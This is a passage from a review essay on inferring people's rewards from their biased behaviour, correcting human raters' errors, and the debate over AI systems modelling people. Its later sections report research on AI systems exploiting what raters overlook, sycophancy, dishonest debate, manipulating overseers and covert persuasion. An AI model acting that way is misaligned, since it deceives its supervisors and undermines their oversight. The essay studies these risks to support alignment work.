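The person considers each action a and the probability P that it leads to each next state s′. They add the immediate reward r to the value of the next state, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and choose the action with the highest total. Chan and colleagues turned each bias into a change to this equation. For example, a lower γ produces short-sightedness, a distorted P produces optimism or an illusion of control, and a noisy choice in place of the maximum produces noisy rationality. Another change makes losses count for more than gains.

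They simulated people with these biases in 20 random problems, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. A program that knew the exact bias then tried to infer the reward function. With 30 observed steps, every bias except the one about gains and losses had at least one setting that made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did.

In a driving simulation, drivers who planned fewer steps ahead revealed more about what they wanted. Those who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way however much they valued speed. Those who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough. With four possible reward functions, the three-step planners' behaviour supplied about half the information needed to identify the right one, while the seven-step planners' behaviour supplied almost none.

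The advantage disappeared when the program wrongly assumed noisy rationality, a mistake that can be worse than making no inference. For example, suppose a short-sighted person keeps taking a nearby reward worth 1 because they never notice a distant one worth 4. Let β = 1 and ignore the cost of distance. A noisily rational person would make this choice with a probability of about 0.05 if the distant reward were worth 4 to them, and 0.5 if it were worth only 1. Collecting more data therefore strengthens the error. Each repetition multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong conclusion, that the distant reward is worth only 1, by about 10.5, and three repetitions multiply them by nearly 1,200.

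In many cases, a program that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This is encouraging for models of memory and attention, whose settings will usually be rough estimates. However, all the people in the study were simulated. Chan and colleagues point out that a test on real people would be hard to score, because researchers cannot directly observe anyone's true reward function.

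Misjudging which options a person noticed can be especially harmful. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations, wrong assumptions about which options a person had considered often did no harm, with a median loss of zero. The largest losses came when the robot wrongly believed that the person had rejected the best option, and the robot was also unaware of some options the person had considered. In the extreme case, the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

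In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether improving a human model always improves the inferred reward function. They first proved that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, no matter how small the model's error is, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs someone whose behaviour differs from the model only in tiny intervals around the actions the system happened to observe. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

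Their second result is more hopeful. Let θ stand for the numbers that define the true reward function and θ̂ for the system's estimate. Then, on average over possible sets of observations,

squared distance between θ̂ and θ ≤ (2/c) × model error

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of the person's actual choices differ from those the model predicts. Halving this error halves the bound. The result requires log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount set by c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises must not become attractive again as the reward rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The condition can fail even in simple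 tasks, such as Hong and colleagues' example on a three-by-three grid.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with human data from Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the position of the pad. Ten people played, and they often crashed before moving far enough sideways because they misjudged gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players, then moved the assumed human model in stages from a nearly perfect player to this imitation. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the model became more human, and no small error in the model caused a huge error in the estimate.

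These results do not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Hong and colleagues assume that the reward is identifiable, meaning that the data and the correct human model together determine the true reward function. Their bound also depends on the gap between the model's predictions and the person's behaviour given the true reward, and nobody can measure that gap without knowing the true reward. The researchers could measure it in Lunar Lander because they knew where the pad was. An assistant doesn't know Alice's true reward, so it could get better at predicting her replies and still infer the opposite of what she wants.

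In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) criticise the bound on other grounds. They say that most real cases violate the assumption of a single best-fitting reward function, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity is typical. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward functions. Doubling every reward changes the distance but not which plans are better, and two reward functions with very small values can be close together yet rank every plan in opposite orders. Using a measure based on how reward functions rank plans, they found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Their analysis concerns what can be guaranteed, so it is compatible with the milder errors that Chan, Hong and their colleagues often saw in small tests.

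A system may also be unable to detect that its model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a standard form of noisy rationality can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. The method always produces a well-defined reward function, but that function may not be the person's own if they are not noisily rational. A close fit to Alice's past behaviour would therefore be poor evidence that noisy rationality describes her.

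### Learning from cases with known goals

One way to add the missing information is to collect behaviour from people whose goals are already known. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do this in *Supervised Reward Inference*, training a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without an explicit model of the planner. They prove that, given enough data and a suitable network, the method approaches the best inference the behaviour allows.

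In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target. The demonstrations showed an arm reaching towards the target without picking anything up. The method inferred rewards from these gestures. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods made no progress. The method also came close to the maximum score on an earlier set of grid problems with several kinds of biased behaviour.

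This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the known rewards provide information that behaviour alone does not. But collecting them can take a lot of work. The main robot experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. When the labels did not cover every situation that the new robot might explore, the method sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit without doing the task.

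Programs generated all the demonstrations. To study human instructors, researchers could assign them goals, for example by paying them to handle a fictional firm's email, and record their mistakes. But Schwarzer and colleagues' guarantee holds only if behaviour relates to goals in the same way during training and use. Training an assistant on such exercises would therefore require assuming that Alice overlooks the same things when the clients are her own.

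## Human supervisors: correcting their errors and the risk of manipulation

Alice can also overlook things when she judges whether an assistant has done what she wanted. Developers depend on judgements like hers when they train language models on people's ratings. If developers know what raters tend to miss, they can correct for it, but a system with the same knowledge could leave its mistakes where raters are unlikely to notice them.

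### Correcting the people who rate AI systems

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs a research programme called the Alignment Project. *Cognitive Science*, one of the programme's research agendas, describes the problem of "systematic human error". Someone could in principle establish the quality of a model's text, code or actions, but the raters know less about the task than the model does. For example, they may have to judge a program by reading it, without being able to tell whether it will run. They also have limited attention, biases and moral blind spots, and training passes their mistakes on to the model.

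UK AISI presents its remedies as open questions. One is whether developers should give more weight to ratings that people are sure of, and less to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. If raters err independently, the best weight for each is the logarithm of the odds that they are right. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4, so one 90% rater outvotes five 60% raters. But weighting by confidence does little to correct errors people don't notice. Alice was probably quite sure of her reply to CharlieCorp because she didn't realize there was anything to question.

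Another remedy is to pool several people's ratings. Suppose each rater independently has a 70% chance of preferring the better of two answers. A majority of three will be right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92%. Now suppose the worse answer has a flaw in its last paragraph, and each rater has a 70% chance of missing the flaw and preferring the worse answer. A majority of eleven will be right only 8% of the time. Pooling reduces random errors but makes shared ones worse, so developers need to know which errors people share. Models of attention and memory could help predict them.

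UK AISI also asks whether raters should discuss their preferences first, and whether giving them more time would improve the ratings enough to make up for collecting fewer. Extra time is wasted on very easy comparisons and on those too hard for more thought to settle. Raters could question the model or have a second copy point out flaws in its argument, but they might ignore this help or trust it too much. When OpenAI tested debates between people, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

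Developers could also try to model the rule behind a person's judgements. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, did this with choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Their model has two stages. First, the person simplifies each fact about a patient, for instance by noting whether the patient has any dependents and ignoring how many. Then the person adds up the simplified facts and compares the patients:

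P(choose A over B) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)])

Aᵢ is fact i about patient A, and hᵢ is the person's rule for scoring that fact. The function σ turns the difference in total score into a probability. If every rule is a straight line, the formula becomes logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and a second dependent adds as much to the score as the first. Cousins and colleagues allowed other shapes, as long as each score only rises or only falls as the fact's value increases. They also allowed one fact to change how the person scores the others.

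They used choices that 55 people had made over ten days in two earlier studies, an average of well over 300 usable choices per person. They fitted a separate model to each person using 70% of the choices and tested it on the rest. They also simulated five decision-makers who followed the kinds of rules people report using.

| Model | Accuracy, study with 15 people | Accuracy, study with 40 people | Accuracy, simulated people |
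|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model predicted about as well as logistic regression, but it has the advantage of describing the rule a person seems to follow. One participant appeared to consider the years of life a transplant would add only when the patient had no dependents, and to care much more about the first dependent than the second. Logistic regression revealed neither pattern, yet its accuracy for this participant was 76%, against 78% for the two-stage model.

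Cousins and colleagues leave the question of whether people understand and trust these models to later studies. It can also be difficult to tell whether a simplification reflects a participant's values or is a shortcut. A participant who ignores a second dependent may believe that it should not matter, or may have been saving effort over hundreds of choices. A system that allocates kidneys on this person's behalf should follow the rule in the first case and correct it in the second.

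Some human limits can be expressed as a single number, such as the driver's reaction time in Critch and Krueger's example of the self-driving car. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found from records of road trials in California that drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to take over after the automation disengaged. At 30 metres per second, a car travels about 25 metres in that time. Reaction times grew as the cars covered more miles autonomously, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to growing trust. These were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so someone reading a message would probably need longer. A system designed around the average would give many drivers too little time.

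In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a workshop at CogSci, the main cognitive science conference, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) say that developers of the leading AI systems have made little use of research on human thinking. They want to recruit cognitive scientists, so they have a reason to stress the gap. For example, psychologists have long known that adding an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, but, according to the proposal, researchers have rarely applied such findings to ratings of open-ended text. They also mention sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. If raters prefer flattering answers, training can exploit that weakness without any developer intending it.

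### The argument against modelling people

Two alignment researchers, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, wanted more work on AI systems that don't model people at all. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, use "human model" for anything a system learns about people's preferences, judgement or thinking, so the term covers both human cognitive models and reward inference. They imagine that developers ask a very capable system to design a new city's public transport. The developers first test it on invented cities, and its designs look good and come with convincing arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant think the developers should trust these results less if the system models people. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

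1. People check the designs by their own judgement, since they have no independent measure of what they would want on reflection.
2. A system that models human judgement knows what people will approve of, as well as something about good transport.
3. Some bad designs look good, and they may be easier to produce than good ones. A system that seeks approval will tend to produce them.
4. Approval is therefore weaker evidence that a design is good.

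They compare the system to a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers. The student's score may rise a lot without their knowledge of the subject improving much.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of a system's designs are good and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones. If the system has no model of people, the inspectors also approve 20% of the bad ones, and an approved design has a 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 82% chance of being good. If the system can predict what inspectors overlook, they might approve 80% of the bad ones, and the chance falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) ≈ 53%, barely above the 50% chance before inspection.

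However, a system that understands passengers should also produce more good designs. If 80% of its designs were good, an approved one would again have an 82% chance of being good, even with the same easily fooled inspectors. The argument therefore holds only if a human model weakens the inspection more than it improves the system's work. Kumar and Garrabrant give reasons to worry about the inspection but no way to measure either effect.

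The argument also requires the system to seek approval, since knowing what people overlook does no harm by itself. This is a reasonable assumption about chatbots, because training on ratings rewards approval directly. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that leaving out human models would not remove the problem, because developers who keep rejecting and repairing systems until the results look right are also selecting for results that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when someone inspects the results, whereas a system with a human model can constantly search for ways to win approval.

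Their other main concern is programming errors. If a mistake reversed the sign of the objective, a system built to solve puzzles would fail at them, while one built around human preferences might pursue what people most want to avoid. A faulty system could also hide its activity or manipulate its overseers more easily if it had a good psychological model of them.

In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger also warn of manipulation. They note that social media companies already model their users to keep them engaged, and they fear that an AI system with sufficiently detailed models could manipulate society as a whole. They also discuss safety tests in which an independent institution would simulate people with accurate human models that it kept secret. They warn that if those models became public, developers could tune unsafe systems to pass. Such secrecy would be awkward for cognitive scientists, who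 normally publish their models so that others can check them; outside researchers found Centaur's weaknesses only because they could run it.

### Whether developers could avoid human models

The obvious reply is that useful tasks require some knowledge of people, and Kumar and Garrabrant largely accept this. Public transport, for example, is for people, so a designer who knows nothing about them will struggle even to define the task. A system could prove theorems without a human model, but it is unclear how theorems alone would bring about a future that people want.

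Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, went further, arguing that a system's usefulness depends on how much information it has about what people want. Each bit of information halves the range of things the system might do, so ten bits reduce about a thousand possibilities to one. A general rule such as "avoid large side effects" supplies only a few bits, and a system with enough information to be very useful would already understand people well. Shah concluded that avoiding human models would mean accepting less capable systems. That could work if governments and companies coordinated closely, or if one developer was far ahead of everyone else. Shah had no firm view on whether such coordination was likely, but he thought such a lead particularly unlikely.

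Garrabrant and Shah returned to the question in a 2021 debate, where Shah argued that human oversight itself teaches a system about people. If people inspect and correct a system's reasoning during training, the system will probably learn what they look for. To prevent this, developers would have to give up a way of catching dangerous reasoning early. Garrabrant replied that manipulation and poor oversight are separate risks, and that both deserve work. He thought avoiding human models deserved more effort because so few people were working on it. Shah saw little chance of success without human models, although he favoured directing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

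Events since 2019 have mostly supported Shah's view. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that a system trained in computer-generated worlds would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. Developers of general assistants chose to train them on human text. An assistant that can write a condolence letter or predict an objection already has some kind of human model, and that model is harder to inspect than the forgetting rate in Zhu and colleagues' maze.

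Explicit cognitive models may still add danger. Liu and colleagues found that language models overestimated human rationality, which suggests that these systems' knowledge of human error was incomplete, at least in 2024. If it still is, a good cognitive model of memory and attention would give an assistant new abilities to help people and to deceive them. If current systems already understand human error well, an explicit model would add little to either ability.

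### Evidence from experiments on persuasion

People who fear manipulation assume that knowing someone's weaknesses gives a system power over them. Experiments on persuasion provide some evidence on this, though persuasion differs from manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them.

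AI systems are now better at persuasion than skilled people, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants discussed British policy questions with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

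The advantage seems to have come from the amount of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Most of the effect on opinions faded with time, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

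None of these experiments compared tailored arguments with generic ones. The closest evidence comes from the human persuaders, who reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making many claims may increase the chance that one suits the listener. If so, an AI system can partly make up for not knowing someone by making more claims.

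In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert influence, which is closer to manipulation. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

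Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that the large effects in studies have carried over to the real world. The covert chatbot had to know each user's opinion to oppose it, but the groups differed in how openly the chatbot argued, so the comparison can't show what that knowledge contributed.

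Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested tailoring directly in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* and found that messages aimed at the individual were not much more persuasive than one generic message. *Just the Facts* (2026), a set of experiments on conspiracy theories, found that the content of the argument mattered far more than several other features. Belief fell by only 3.8 points when the AI argued without facts, compared with 9.1 points when it used facts and participants knew it was trying to persuade them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), however, reports that a chatbot's hidden adaptation to people's bodily signals did affect persuasion, though the experiment covered only 96 conversations.

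So far, there is little sign that a detailed model of an individual makes an AI system much more persuasive about politics. This is somewhat reassuring about the manipulation of whole societies, but less so about supervision. Someone can get a flaw past a reviewer without changing the reviewer's opinions, just by knowing what the reviewer won't check, and none of these experiments measured that. Hackenburg and colleagues did find that participants could barely tell when they were being misled. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's view that approval is weak evidence, although the AI in this case needed only a large volume of claims, not special knowledge of the person. Supervisors are also more exposed than the chatbot users in Velez and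 colleagues' experiment, because those users could ignore politics altogether, while a supervisor's job is to read what the system writes.
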